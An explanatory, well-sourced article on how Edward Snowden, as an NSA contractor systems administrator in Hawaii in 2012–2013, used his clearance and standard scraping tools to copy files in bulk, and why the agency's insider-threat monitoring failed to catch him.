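# How Edward Snowden collected NSA files as a systems administrator in Hawaii

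## The systems administrator's job at NSA Hawaii, and the sources on the case

Edward Snowden is an American computer technician who copied classified documents in bulk from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, while working as a contractor at its sites in Hawaii. The bulk copying began in July 2012, when he worked for Dell, and ended in May 2013, when he worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He then flew to Hong Kong, and on June 5, 2013 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first story based on the documents. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016, "the House report"), Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents. People still dispute why he did it and whether he was right, but neither question has much bearing on how he copied the files.

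For most of that time Snowden was a systems administrator, a person who installs, configures and maintains computers and networks for others to use. Administrators add and delete accounts, install software, move data when a disk fills up and restore servers after a crash. Much of this requires more rights than an ordinary user has, and these extra rights are called privileged access. In an August 2016 report on the NSA's controls (the Pentagon audit), the Department of Defense Inspector General used the NSA's own policy to define privileged access as access above the level that normal processes and system operations need.

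The reach of these rights depends on which machines the administrator runs, and rights over one server do not automatically extend to the next. Eric Chiu, president of a computer security company, told The New York Times in June 2013 that administrators have "godlike access" to the systems they manage, and USENIX's *Sysadmins in the Spotlight* repeated the remark. In his August 2013 essay *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that Snowden's job required access to many of the agency's computers and to everything on them, so he could copy documents he had no need to see. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had that level of authority "in certain sections" of the network, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors.

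Running a server, reading a file on it and being authorized to know what the file contains are separate matters. An analyst can read a report if the server's settings let her account open it. The server's administrator may be able to open the report, copy it or change the settings, whatever permissions his own account started with, because someone has to be able to repair the settings when they go wrong. Whether either of them is authorized to read the report depends on clearance and need to know. A clearance is the result of a background investigation and makes a person eligible to see secrets of a given level. Need to know is a judgement that the person's work requires this particular material. Software can easily check a clearance, but need to know is much harder to write into a server's settings. Where nobody has done so, a person can open a file in the normal way, without special rights,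 and still not be authorized to read it.

Snowden's clearance alone seems to have let him open most of what he took. Lonny Anderson, who ran the NSA's Technology Directorate, gave an interview to Wittes and Chesney (2013), in *Lawfare Podcast Episode #54*, and Shane Harris of Foreign Policy wrote it up in an article that ran in Australia as SBS's *Comment*. Anderson said that "the lion's share" was open to Snowden because he held a TS/SCI clearance (top secret, with access to "sensitive compartmented information"). Administrator rights added a small portion, but by Anderson's account they also let Snowden get data off the network, which a normal user could not have done.

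Thousands of NSA people with the same clearance as Snowden could have read the documents, but on Anderson's own evidence, considerably fewer could also have carried them out in bulk. Harris therefore went too far in concluding that any of those thousands could have done what Snowden did.

### Shared files, networks and certificates

A clearance gave access to so much because intelligence managers chose to widen sharing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Investigators had blamed the failure to "connect the dots" partly on agencies not knowing what other agencies knew. Anderson said in the Lawfare interview that 70 percent of the NSA's workforce in 2013 had joined since the attacks, so most employees had known only wide sharing. Officials told NPR (*Officials*, 2013) that the leaked memoranda, slides, reports and court orders had all been in a file-sharing area of the agency's intranet,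 where analysts could read and discuss them. Anyone with the clearance could get in. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, told NPR that the agency had to share information quickly with people who needed it and also keep it from people who could do harm with it, and that no sensible policy could drop either aim. Schneier admits that his remedy, giving each worker access only to what the task requires, slows down an organisation whose tasks keep changing.

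The documents came from two networks, NSANet and JWICS. NSANet is the agency's internal classified network and is still in service; DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported an outage on it in November 2026. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is a top-secret network that the US intelligence agencies share. (The House Intelligence Committee expanded the acronym incorrectly.) On these networks the NSA ran servers with Microsoft SharePoint, a commercial product that stores an office's documents in a central library. Everyone with permission can browse the library as web pages, and an administrator maintains it.

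A user also needed a public key infrastructure (PKI) certificate to access classified material. The certificate is a digital identity document that works with a secret key and a password, and NSA systems checked it before granting access. The server treats anyone who presents a valid certificate and the right password as the person named on the certificate, so someone using a borrowed certificate gets its owner's permissions.

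In 2012, NSA Hawaii was partway through replacing ordinary desktop computers with thin clients, terminals that provide a screen and keyboard while a central server handles the computing and storage. It had recently bought a lot of ordinary desktops and did not want to waste them, so it used many of them only to run a virtual desktop, a compromise known as thin-on-thick. Their users saw the same central desktop as everyone else but still had a complete computer under the desk.

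### From the CIA to the Kunia tunnel

Snowden got his top-secret clearance in 2005 through a University of Maryland language research centre, where he worked at the lobby reception desk. After less than a year installing software for the CIA through a contractor, he joined the agency itself in August 2006 as a telecommunications officer. The House Intelligence Committee called this an entry-level support job. Barton Gellman, a journalist to whom Snowden later gave documents, wrote in a commentary for The Century Foundation that the job made him responsible for all the classified technology in US embassies overseas, with a posting to Geneva under diplomatic cover. Both descriptions may be fair, since a junior technician can look after very sensitive equipment.

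In March 2009 Perot Systems, an NSA contractor, proposed Snowden as a systems administrator. NSA security staff looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved his access in early April. Dell bought Perot that year, and Snowden spent a little over a year administering systems at NSA sites abroad. When Dell tried to move him to CIA work in late 2010, the CIA denied him access to its information because of something in the shared database. Censors have blacked out what it was. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a job that needed no clearance.

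His routine background reinvestigation, finished in May 2011, missed all this. A government review after the leak called it "incomplete" because the investigators had not verified his CIA employment or spoken to his supervisors there. They had used his mother and his girlfriend as character references.

After a leave of absence, Snowden took a job as a general systems administrator at NSA Hawaii and moved there at the end of March 2012. He first had to take a polygraph examination, which was inconclusive, and then another, which he passed. He looked after the agency's servers for Dell, a subcontractor to CACI International.

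Most of the staff had moved into a new building at the start of 2012, but Snowden and the other technical support workers stayed behind in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground complex the military built during World War Two for assembling aircraft. In June 2012 he installed a patch meant to close a vulnerability on a group of servers that supported NSA field sites. It crashed the servers, and several sites lost their network access. Heated e-mails followed. The committee's staff treated them as a clue to Snowden's state of mind, but the incident is better evidence of how many sites one contractor's routine work could affect.

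Part of Snowden's job was moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers. Accounts differ on why. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that the files were for other NSA Hawaii employees to use. Officials told NPR that he was moving especially sensitive documents to a more secure location. Anderson, in the interview that Harris reported, said the documents were going to a part of the network where the agency would "tag" them to track who read and shared them. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026), a post on the signals-intelligence weblog Electrospaces, places him in an "Office of Information Sharing", which fits the committee's version best. He may well have moved files for all three purposes over a year.

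In all of these accounts, Snowden's job routinely involved copying documents in bulk from one server to another, so anyone who saw him do it would have had no reason to stop him. "He was observed," an official told NPR, "but it was his job." If Anderson was right about the tagging, the project that made Snowden's copying look routine was intended partly to catch improper access.

Snowden was a systems administrator for Dell from March 2012 and an analyst for Booz Allen Hamilton from late March 2013, but the two jobs have been confused since 2013. Officials continued to call him a systems administrator without saying for whom, and many readers assumed they meant Booz Allen, the employer he named in public. But in the video in which he identified himself, as Dark Reading pointed out, he said that he had worked for Booz Allen as an "infrastructure analyst". South China Morning Post's *Edward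 Snowden's bland job title hid his real power* suggested that officials avoided that title because it invited questions about how the agency breaks into networks. The committee gave his title as SIGINT (signals intelligence) Development Analyst, which is not an administrator's title either. Even careful outlets confused the two jobs. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* used the remark about moving files to explain what he could do as a Booz Allen contractor, although he moved files as part of his work for Dell.

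### How far to trust the accounts

No court has heard evidence on how Snowden collected the files. The United States charged him in June 2013, and he has been in Russia since that month. The public record consists of what interested parties chose to release.

The fullest account is the House report, which the committee's staff spent two years preparing. They requested hundreds of documents and visited both of Snowden's workplaces in Hawaii. To avoid disturbing a future prosecution, they did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible witness. They also did not question his co-workers, but talked to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The co-workers' remarks, such as those about his lateness or his politics, therefore reached the committee through officials' memories of written summaries.

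The technical passages are better supported. Their footnotes mostly cite an October 2014 NSA paper on Snowden's methods, which drew on forensic work. Although the paper comes from the agency he embarrassed, it is a written account by people with access to the logs.

The committee published a three-page summary in September 2016 and the 37-page text, heavily redacted, that December. Gellman, who declared his own interest and was writing a book on the subject, called the summary "aggressively dishonest". He examined its six examples of Snowden's alleged lies and rejected four outright. According to the summary, for instance, Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency, but Gellman had seen a diploma dated June 2004 and the Maryland test report, which showed a score of 3,550, with 2,250 needed to pass. The summary also attributed Snowden's Army discharge to shin splints, but the Army papers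 Gellman examined recorded stress fractures in both legs.

When the longer text came out, The Intercept, two of whose founders had received documents from Snowden, cited reporting that the text contained contrary evidence missing from the summary. The footnotes do contain such evidence. One mentions an associate's claim to have seen the school records, but counters it with a 2006 forum post in which Snowden wrote that he had no diploma. Another acknowledges that untreated shin splints can become fractures.

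Gellman looks right on these points, which are a reason to discount what the committee wrote about Snowden's character. They cast less doubt on its account of the copying, which Gellman hardly discussed because the summary contains little about it. As The Intercept observed, much of the explanation of how Snowden took the files is still secret in the longer version.

Gellman did have a strong objection to the figure of 1.5 million. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything he could reach, and Alexander as saying that the NSA could count only what Snowden had touched and *may* have downloaded. The committee wrote "more than 1.5 million" in its summary and "nearly 1.5 million" further on, and it left out 374,000 blank documents he also downloaded. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth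 of one percent of the total. It is safest to treat 1.5 million as the agencies' estimate of what he copied or could have copied, and certainly not as a count of what he gave to journalists.

*Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a one-page memo from the NSA's legislative affairs director, is narrower than the House report. It reports that an NSA civilian admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his PKI certificate. This admission is stronger evidence than most of what the House committee had, but it covers only one man. The memo also does not independently corroborate the House report, because the committee's staff cited an NSA memo of the same date for their statement about a co-worker who resigned.

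The Pentagon audit, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) described as heavily redacted when it was released, covers what the NSA fixed after the theft. The auditors visited four sites, none of them in Hawaii, and mentioned the theft only in a footnote. They dated it from August 2012. The committee dated the start of the mass downloading to July 12, and according to the Electrospaces post, Snowden was hoarding information soon after he arrived that spring. The dates probably differ because they mark different steps, namely taking files out of the building, downloading in bulk, and saving documents for himself.

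Anonymous officials quoted in the press are the weakest source, and they contradict each other. Nextgov's *The Staggering Power of NSA Systems Administrators* (August 2013) relayed an NBC report in which an unnamed source called Snowden a "ghost user" who left no signature on NSANet. A month later an unnamed official told NPR that Snowden "wasn't a ghost", and in December Anderson said on the record that Snowden "was not a ghost". The wording is so similar that the unnamed official may have been Anderson. Still, the NSA later reconstructed much of what Snowden had done, which would have been difficult if he had left no trace.

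It is less clear how complete the reconstruction was. Anderson claimed in September 2013 to have "an extremely good idea" of exactly what data Snowden got access to. In December, WGBH (2013) relayed a New York Times report that investigators might never know all that he extracted from the Hawaii site, which lacked the agency's newest monitoring system. Both can be true, since an agency may know which files someone could open without knowing which ones he took.

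Snowden's 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, is the only first-hand account of the copying, and he wrote it with criminal charges outstanding. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* quotes him as saying that nearly all the documents he later disclosed "came to me through Heartbeat", a program he had built with his boss's approval to help colleagues find files from NSANet and JWICS. The committee's staff described download tools and searches of other people's drives. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, since Snowden was describing only what he gave to journalists and the staff were describing everything they believed he took.

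## Why NSA Hawaii lacked the newest monitoring software, 2010 to 2013

The monitoring system that NSA Hawaii lacked was part of the government's response to an earlier leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army private analysing intelligence in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secrets. According to a 2013 Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted, Manning had downloaded an entire State Department database that every intelligence agency could search.

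The White House published its plan on December 1, 2010, in *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure*. Software would monitor activity on all the intelligence agencies' classified computers and flag unusual behaviour for a staff of analysts to review. The Defense Department was working on a system similar to credit card companies' fraud checks.

In 2011, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt automated systems for detecting insider threats. Section 402 of that year's intelligence bill gave the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, until October 1, 2012 to have a basic system running in every agency and until October 1, 2013 to have it fully running, according to *Senate Report 112-12*. The House Intelligence Committee had proposed the same dates. The Federation of American Scientists, in *House Intel Bill Mandates Insider Threat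 Detection*, found it curious that the committee showed so little urgency.

President Obama issued *Executive Order 13587* on October 7, 2011. It required every agency with access to classified networks to run a programme against insider threats, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately have, and gave a new task force a year to write minimum standards. It also made the director of the NSA and the Secretary of Defense jointly responsible for setting technical standards for classified networks across the government and checking that other agencies met them. At the time, the NSA's own offices in Hawaii were still waiting for the newest monitoring software.

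Congress postponed both deadlines in the 2011 law by a year at the administration's request. "We extended the deadline so the government wouldn't be in violation," a congressional aide told The Washington Times (2013), and the aide blamed the delay for Snowden's success. According to the secret budget files that Snowden leaked to the Post, the work of dealing with Manning's leaks had caused earlier delays.

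The dates only partly support the aide's claim. Snowden began his mass downloading on July 12, 2012, more than eleven weeks before the first of the original deadlines, and he left Hawaii in May 2013, before even the original deadline for the full system. If Congress had kept the original deadlines, the law would have required a basic system for roughly the last seven months of the copying.

### How the software works

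The NSA bought its monitoring software from a division of Raytheon, a large defence contractor, according to Reuters' *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013). Reuters did not name the product, but it was probably SureView, which Raytheon was already selling. Raytheon (2011) had announced that a Pentagon research project on insiders would use data from SureView.

SC Media's review *Raytheon* describes a later version of the monitoring software. A small program called the agent runs on every computer and records what the user does. It sends the records to a server called the collector, which stores them, and analysts examine them from a separate workbench. The system can e-mail an alert when somebody breaks a rule the organisation has written.

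Suppose an office sets a rule that flags anyone who copies more than 500 documents in an hour. The agent on an employee's computer records each copy with her name, the time and the file, and sends the records to the collector. If she copies a 501st document within the hour, an analyst gets an alert. The analyst can review her earlier records, or replay what she did, before deciding whether to call her supervisor. Somebody has to find out why she copied the documents, because the records don't show whether she was stealing them or moving them to a new server.

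Much of the difficulty is in choosing the rules. In slides on employee monitoring, Raytheon (2010) advised customers to plan for typical investigations and choose triggers that would limit false alarms. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, expected this to be especially hard in intelligence agencies because their employees have so many different levels of authorization. He told Reuters that alarms over unusual but legitimate work "could easily get out of hand" (The Gazette, *U.S. agencies moving slowly to tighten data security, despite major leaks*, 2013). Software that could detect a trusted employee soon after he became a threat, without someone first writing the right rule, was still a research goal in 2011, and the Pentagon project with the SureView data aimed to produce it.

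### Too little bandwidth

One official told Reuters that Hawaii lacked the software mainly because the site had too little network bandwidth to install it comfortably and make sure it worked. Officials said the same problem had made intelligence agencies slower to install such software than the rest of the government, including the Defense Department. In a story The Gazette ran a week later, officials in charge of data security added that the software uses a lot of computing and communications capacity and slows the systems it runs on.

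The network capacity that monitoring software needs depends on how much it records. The figures for Hawaii are secret, so this example uses an imaginary site with 1,000 computers and a 100-megabit-per-second link to the mainland. The load on the link is the number of computers multiplied by the data each one sends per second.

If each agent sends one line of text per action, say 5,000 lines of 500 bytes over an eight-hour day, each computer produces 2.5 megabytes and the site produces 2.5 gigabytes. Spread over the day, that is about 0.7 megabits per second, less than one percent of the link's capacity. If each agent also sends a 100-kilobyte picture of the screen every five seconds, so that analysts can replay what happened, each computer needs another 160 kilobits per second. The site then needs 160 megabits per second for the pictures, which is more than the link can carry even with no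 other traffic.

The officials' explanation is therefore believable for full recording, but much less so for a simple log of who copied what. Even full recordings could in principle have stayed in Hawaii, because SureView, as SC Media described it, could use several collectors, which would let a site store recordings on a local server and send only the alerts to headquarters. That would have cost money, and the recordings would still have added traffic to the network inside the building, which may be the bottleneck the official meant. "Too little bandwidth" probably meant that the NSA could have monitored Hawaii but was unwilling to slow the site's work or pay for more equipment.

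It is also unclear how much of Snowden's copying the explanation covers. Reuters was describing the Remote Operations Center, the new building that opened in January 2012, and treated it as the place where he downloaded the files. But until spring 2013 he copied files in the Kunia tunnel. If the new building lacked the capacity, the old tunnel very likely did too, but the officials Reuters cited did not say so.

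An NSA spokeswoman told Reuters that the agency opens a facility only after meeting all the "regulatory, statutory, and infrastructure requirements". In January 2012, a facility could meet those requirements without anti-leak software, because the first legal deadline for the software was still nine months away.

Besides the bandwidth problem, the software was expensive, and Clapper admitted to lawmakers in closed briefings that installing it was proving harder and slower than the agencies had expected. Some agencies had been quicker to set up units, sometimes staffed by contractors, to take employees' tips about colleagues' behaviour. An official told Reuters that this caused resentment, often among technical staff who disliked being monitored by another group.

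One official said the congressional oversight committees had repeatedly complained to the administration that agencies, including spy agencies, were too slow to install updated security software. The committees had also agreed to the first extension. By October 2013, four months after the first stories based on Snowden's documents, the agencies had asked for time beyond October 2014, and Congress had so far refused.

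### Logs, alerts and blocking

Reuters called the missing product "anti-leak software", but it probably would not have stopped the copying. Even without it, Hawaii probably kept some record of what its staff did.

An audit log is a record of actions on a system, and people usually read it after something has gone wrong. Robert Litt, the top lawyer in Clapper's office, told a closed Senate hearing in February 2012 that every intelligence agency could already audit and monitor its systems, though some had "less mature programs". A review had found no case in which an agency could not produce audit information on request. Nextgov's *New details on IC's insider threat patrol* (2016) reported his testimony after the government released it. Producing records on request is a modest test, because an agency can do it even if nobody has looked at them before.

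Hawaii seems to have passed that test. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktop computers while connected to its networks, and that Snowden knew this.

The NSA also had some real-time alerts, which notify someone while the activity is still under way. According to the committee, Snowden's copying did not trigger any of the agency's alerts for abnormal network traffic, because his job involved large transfers. The published text doesn't specify whether the NSA had exempted administrators from the alerts or set the threshold too high to catch him.

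Either choice would have been understandable. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an analyst normally moves 200 megabytes a day and an administrator 50 gigabytes. If each copies an extra 5 gigabytes in one day, the analyst's total rises to 26 times its usual level, while the administrator's rises by 10 percent. An administrator's workload could easily vary by more than that from day to day. An alert sensitive enough to catch the extra copying would keep going off for innocent reasons, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

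Blocking goes further than detection, because the system refuses to make the copy or locks the account. Reuters described blocking insiders as the purpose of the Raytheon software, but SC Media's reviewer called SureView "largely an investigative platform". Section 402 called on the intelligence agencies only to detect misuse. Congress wanted more for the Pentagon, and the defence bill of December 2011 called for technology to prevent the unauthorized export of information from a network or make it unusable once exported, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Congress Enacts Insider Threat Detection Program* (2011). Nextgov's *Defense bill tackles WikiLeaks-style insider threats* (2011) reported that the Pentagon's monitoring system was due by October 2012, a deadline the White House had thought too tight.

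Blocking an administrator by mistake can interrupt a repair. In an interview carried by SBS, the NSA's technology director, Lonny Anderson, said the agency would in future lock people out of its networks if they removed data without authorization. It evidently had no general measure of that kind in 2013.

People disputed how closely the NSA was watching its staff in 2013. The Post reported from the leaked budget files that the agency planned at least 4,000 probes of suspicious or abnormal staff activity that year, after going through trillions of keystrokes by employees. Two people familiar with the software told the paper, in the story the Press Herald reprinted, that it might flag activity such as downloading multiple documents or opening classified databases that a person did not normally use. Snowden had been downloading multiple documents for months.

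The agency answered in *Correcting The Record On "Possible Insider Threats"* (2013) that the 4,000 were periodic re-investigations of civilian employees, the kind of routine check Snowden had been through in 2011. National Review quoted the budget as referring to "a minimum of 4,000 periodic reinvestigations of potential insider compromise", wording that gives some support to both sides.

The NSA is probably right that the 4,000 were periodic reinvestigations, the ordinary name for repeat background checks. CBS News reported that the budget papers went to Congress in February 2012, and an agency can schedule background checks that far ahead but can hardly know how many of its staff will behave suspiciously. The same budget also mentioned scanning the NSA's systems for "anomalies and alerts", so the correction does not rule out that the agency was monitoring people. But an NSA spokeswoman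 told the Post that the 4,000 did not include contractors, so the plan would have missed Snowden under either reading.

### Whether Fort Meade would have caught him

In February 2014 officials told The New York Times that Snowden would almost certainly have been caught if he had worked at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Fort Meade had monitors to detect when someone was opening and downloading a huge volume of data, but the Hawaii outpost had not yet received the upgrade. "Some place had to be last," one official said in the article, which a discussion forum reposted as *Snowden Used Cheap Web Crawler*. Scripps News took this to mean that Hawaii was the last NSA facility to get the upgrade, but the remark doesn't establish that.

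Raytheon's monitoring software ran on each user's computer, so a copy on a desktop in Maryland could not record what someone did at a desktop in Hawaii, even if both users opened the same file.

The best argument for the officials' claim is the kind of software Snowden used. He collected files with programs that automatically fetch page after page, and the officials told the Times that such programs almost never ran on the NSA's internal systems. A rule that detected the programs themselves would not have had to distinguish his copying from his large legitimate transfers. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee listed automatic detection of the malicious use of such tools among several "relatively simple changes" that would have greatly reduced what he could remove, or stopped him altogether. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had discussed the case at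 length with intelligence officials, told the Times that the NSA had the solution but had not "push[ed] it out fast enough".

But the committee also wrote that the tools were on the classified networks for legitimate use by administrators. This is consistent with what the Times's officials said if administrators had the tools but seldom used them. Even then, either the rule or an analyst reviewing each case would have had to distinguish malicious use from ordinary maintenance.

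People in Hawaii noticed Snowden's activity even without the newest monitoring software. In 2012 a fellow systems administrator saw that his personal network drive was using far more space than most employees' drives and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer consistent with his job. An official told the Times that others at the agency had "challenged" him a few times. On at least one occasion he explained that he was responsible for routine network maintenance, which could include backing up systems and moving information to local servers. Since those were his duties, his supervisor would probably have given the same explanation to an analyst at Fort Meade who called about an alert.

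An analyst who gets many false alarms has even more reason to accept such an answer. Aftergood, who took the 4,000 planned cases to be alerts, said the agency would need to change its threshold if only two or three turned out to be actual threats. In his example, more than 99.9 percent of the cases would be innocent.

Anderson's evidence also counts against the officials' account. He acknowledged in the 2013 interview that the NSA's controls were not designed to alert anyone when a systems administrator removed documents, and he was describing the agency as a whole, not Hawaii. He ran the agency's networks and spoke under his own name, whereas the Times's officials were anonymous and had some interest in blaming an installation schedule. Both accounts could be true if the monitors at Fort Meade reacted to bulk downloading but nothing reacted when an administrator took the files away. In that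 case, headquarters could have caught Snowden only while he was downloading, when his job gave him the best excuse.

The software was also weak at monitoring administrators. Intelligence Community News' *Raytheon's 'SureView' beefs up detection of malicious insider threats* covered a release that added a set of rules for privileged users, whose violations, according to the announcement, "often go undetected". This suggests that the standard rules had not dealt well with people like Snowden, though it does not prove that the version at Fort Meade would have missed him. In 2016, the Pentagon's auditors found that the NSA still had not fully implemented technology to oversee its privileged users.

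Dale Meyerrose, a retired general and the first chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, told The Washington Times that the problem was "human reliability", not technology. He was right that no system could make every employee trustworthy, but monitoring can still make a theft harder to sustain. Snowden's mass downloading went on for about ten months. At Fort Meade he would have been more likely to set off alerts, and a series of alerts would have been harder to explain away than an occasional question from a colleague. An analyst who compared the recordings with the files Snowden had been told to move might well have caught him. But someone would have had to make that comparison, and the evidence does not justify the officials' "almost certainly".

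An intelligence official told the Times that Snowden "was either very lucky or very strategic." Investigators could not say whether he had ended up at a poorly defended site by chance or had gone to Hawaii because he knew it lacked the upgrade.

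## Bulk downloading with standard tools from July 2012

The House Intelligence Committee dated the start of Snowden's mass downloading to July 12, 2012, about three and a half months after he moved to Hawaii. In the August 2013 Reuters article *Snowden Downloaded NSA Secrets While Working For Dell, Sources Say*, Hosenball had already reported that the downloading began in April 2012. His anonymous sources said that some of the April material described how the NSA collected internet traffic from fibre-optic cables, including transoceanic ones. They also said Snowden had left an "electronic footprint" that showed when he accessed the documents.

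Both dates can be right if Snowden saved particular documents in April and began using automatic tools in July. The footprint alone is weak evidence of copying, since it records only that an account opened a file, and opening files was part of Snowden's work. July 12 is the better date for the bulk copying because the committee took it from a timeline that the NSA prepared in 2014, after a much longer investigation.

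The committee also used the date to argue about motive. Snowden has said his "breaking point" was the congressional testimony that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave in March 2013, but by then the mass downloading had been going on for eight months. The committee's summary pointed instead to the quarrel over the crashed servers. It said the downloads began two weeks after Snowden's reprimand, but the reprimand is dated June 22, so the gap was nearly three weeks. If Hosenball's sources were right about April, the quarrel can't have started the collecting, though it may have sped it up.

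### How the tools worked

According to the committee, none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He began with wget, a free program in use since the 1990s, and DownThemAll, a free add-on for the Firefox web browser. Both are scraping tools, which download many pages or files automatically, and both were already on the NSA's classified networks for administrators to use legitimately.

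Both tools were designed to download large numbers of files over slow or unstable connections, which would have been useful to administrators in Hawaii, whose servers exchanged files with the mainland.

The committee described the tools as "non-interactive", meaning that they keep running with nobody at the keyboard. In the simplest case, the user gives the program a list of addresses, and the program requests each page in turn from a server. The server checks whether the user's account has permission to see the page, just as it would if the user had clicked on a link, and sends the page if so. The program saves each page it receives as a file.

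The program downloads only what its user could have opened by hand, so it does not need to break into a server. What it can collect depends on the user's permissions, and Snowden's were very broad.

For the same reason, encryption would probably not have stopped the scraping. A February 2014 New York Times article, which a forum reposted as *Snowden Used Cheap Web Crawler*, mentioned a dispute over whether the NSA should encrypt all its data "at rest", meaning while stored on a server. This encryption hinders someone who copies files directly from the server's disks. But a server normally decrypts a page before sending it to an account with permission, even if a scraping tool is using that account.

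Snowden sometimes wrote simple scripts, or short programs, to produce the lists of addresses. The committee gave the example of a set of NSA webpages numbered in order. If an office kept its reports on pages numbered 1 to 5,000, a script could list every address almost instantly, and the person running it wouldn't need to know what any of the reports were about.

The officials cited by the Times described a somewhat different method. They said Snowden had used a web crawler, which copies a page, then follows its links and copies the pages they lead to. They compared it to Googlebot, which Google uses to find new pages for its search engine. The user can limit how many links deep the crawler goes, and each extra step can add many more pages. If every page links to 20 pages the crawler hasn't yet seen, the first step from the starting page adds 20 pages, the second 400, the third 8,000 and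 the fourth 160,000. The real numbers would be lower because pages often link to the same places. Crawlers still work very well on densely linked sites such as the NSA's internal wikis, which staff wrote together as people do on Wikipedia, and which were prominent among the files Snowden took.

The committee and the Times may not have been describing the same software. The officials declined to name the crawler or to say whether Snowden had written any of it, and the Times called wget "less powerful" than the tool he used. The officials may have meant another program, such as Heartbeat, the document index Snowden says he built. Or the reporters may have underrated wget, which can follow links as well as work through a list. The committee relied on an NSA paper about Snowden's methods, so there is little reason to doubt that he used the two tools it named, but he may have used others.

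The NSA had reason to be wary of wget in particular. Evidence at Chelsea Manning's court-martial showed that Manning had used it to download batches of the files that went to WikiLeaks. According to the Times, this led the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change how they handled secrets. But deleting wget from the networks would have achieved little by itself, because an administrator who can write scripts can write a basic replacement.

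### About 4,900 documents a day

From July 12, 2012 to May 17, 2013, the last Friday before Snowden flew to Hong Kong, is 309 days. If he copied 1.5 million documents in that time, the average was

1,500,000 ÷ 309 ≈ 4,900 documents a day.

Counting only weekdays, of which there were about 220, and eight hours in each, he would have copied one document roughly every four seconds.

Opening and saving 1.5 million documents by hand, at one a minute, would take 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years at 2,000 working hours a year. People dispute the total, but even a tenth as many documents would have taken fifteen months of full-time work, and Snowden had about ten months. A senior intelligence official told the Times, "We do not believe this was an individual sitting at a machine," and called the process "quite automated".

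A tool that fetched one document a second, day and night, would copy all 1.5 million in less than three weeks, so the speed of the tools can't explain why the copying went on for ten months. Snowden may have needed the time to find new sources or to get the files out of the building. The number of files he copied each day may also have varied widely, with large downloads on some days and none on others.

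The network load could also have been small. The average size of the documents is not public, but at one megabyte each, 4,900 documents come to 4.9 gigabytes a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is less than half a megabit per second. An office whose administrators regularly moved whole document libraries might not have noticed the extra traffic.

### Whether Snowden chose what to take

According to the Times, Snowden appeared to have set which subjects the crawler searched for and how deeply it followed links. The House Intelligence Committee gave a nearly opposite account, writing that neither tool targeted areas of possible concern for privacy or civil liberties and that Snowden downloaded "all information" from the NSA's internal networks and from the classified webpages of other intelligence agencies.

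In CBS News' *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* (2013), the interviewer asked Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's task force on the leaks, whether Snowden took everything he had access to or was "a careful shopper". Ledgett answered that Snowden had used tools to "scrape information from websites", which confirms the method but does not establish whether he was selective.

The committee's "all" is hard to take literally, because the committee also says the tools worked from lists of addresses, and Snowden had to decide what went on those lists. He probably chose sites or subjects rather than individual documents, and the tools copied whatever they found there.

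The best evidence that Snowden did not choose documents individually is that he downloaded 374,000 blank ones, which came from an Army system for processing messages. A program working through a list would save that many empty documents, but a person picking out documents to read would not. The committee left the blank documents out of its total of 1.5 million. With them included, about one in five of the documents he downloaded was blank.

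How Snowden copied the files affects what officials could infer from their contents. Clapper said Snowden's search terms had yielded a disproportionately large number of documents about American military movements, preparations and abilities. The Times treated the reason for this as an open question. Snowden said through his lawyer that officials were relying on "a baseless premise, which is that I was after military information". The disproportion is evidence against him if he typed in military search terms, but only weak evidence of what he wanted if the tools copied everything on the sites they reached. A top-secret network shared by the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Defense Department, would naturally hold a lot of military material.

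The committee could fairly object that Snowden did not limit himself to the surveillance programmes he later criticised. But it also found that the tools downloaded everything, which weakens the suspicion that he was looking for military secrets.

Snowden may never have opened most of the files. Some of the material indicated that he had "accessed" it, but experts told the Times that the program running on his behalf may have done so. The committee also thought that even Snowden probably didn't know the full contents of all 1.5 million documents.

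### The colleague who noticed the full drive

Snowden first saved what he gathered on his personal drive on the NSA's network. Ledgett told CBS News that Snowden had put the scraped material "into a place where he could download it". While the copies were on that drive, other administrators could see how much space they took up.

In 2012, a fellow administrator asked Snowden about his unusually full drive. Snowden gave a work-related answer, part of which censors have removed. The colleague apparently accepted it, and Snowden continued copying files.

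Ledgett's version makes the missed chance look worse. According to CBS News' *What 60 Minutes learned about Edward Snowden*, he said that more than one system administrator had detected Snowden downloading confidential documents, and that Snowden gave them a good "story" when they asked. Detecting those downloads would be a much stronger warning sign than finding a full drive, which might contain backups or software.

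It is also unclear how often anyone questioned Snowden. The Times's official described a few challenges, while The Guardian's *Snowden used simple technology to mine NSA computer networks* (2014) mentioned only "a brief challenge from agency officials". The question about the drive may have been one of these challenges, perhaps the one he answered by citing network maintenance, or it may have been a separate incident.

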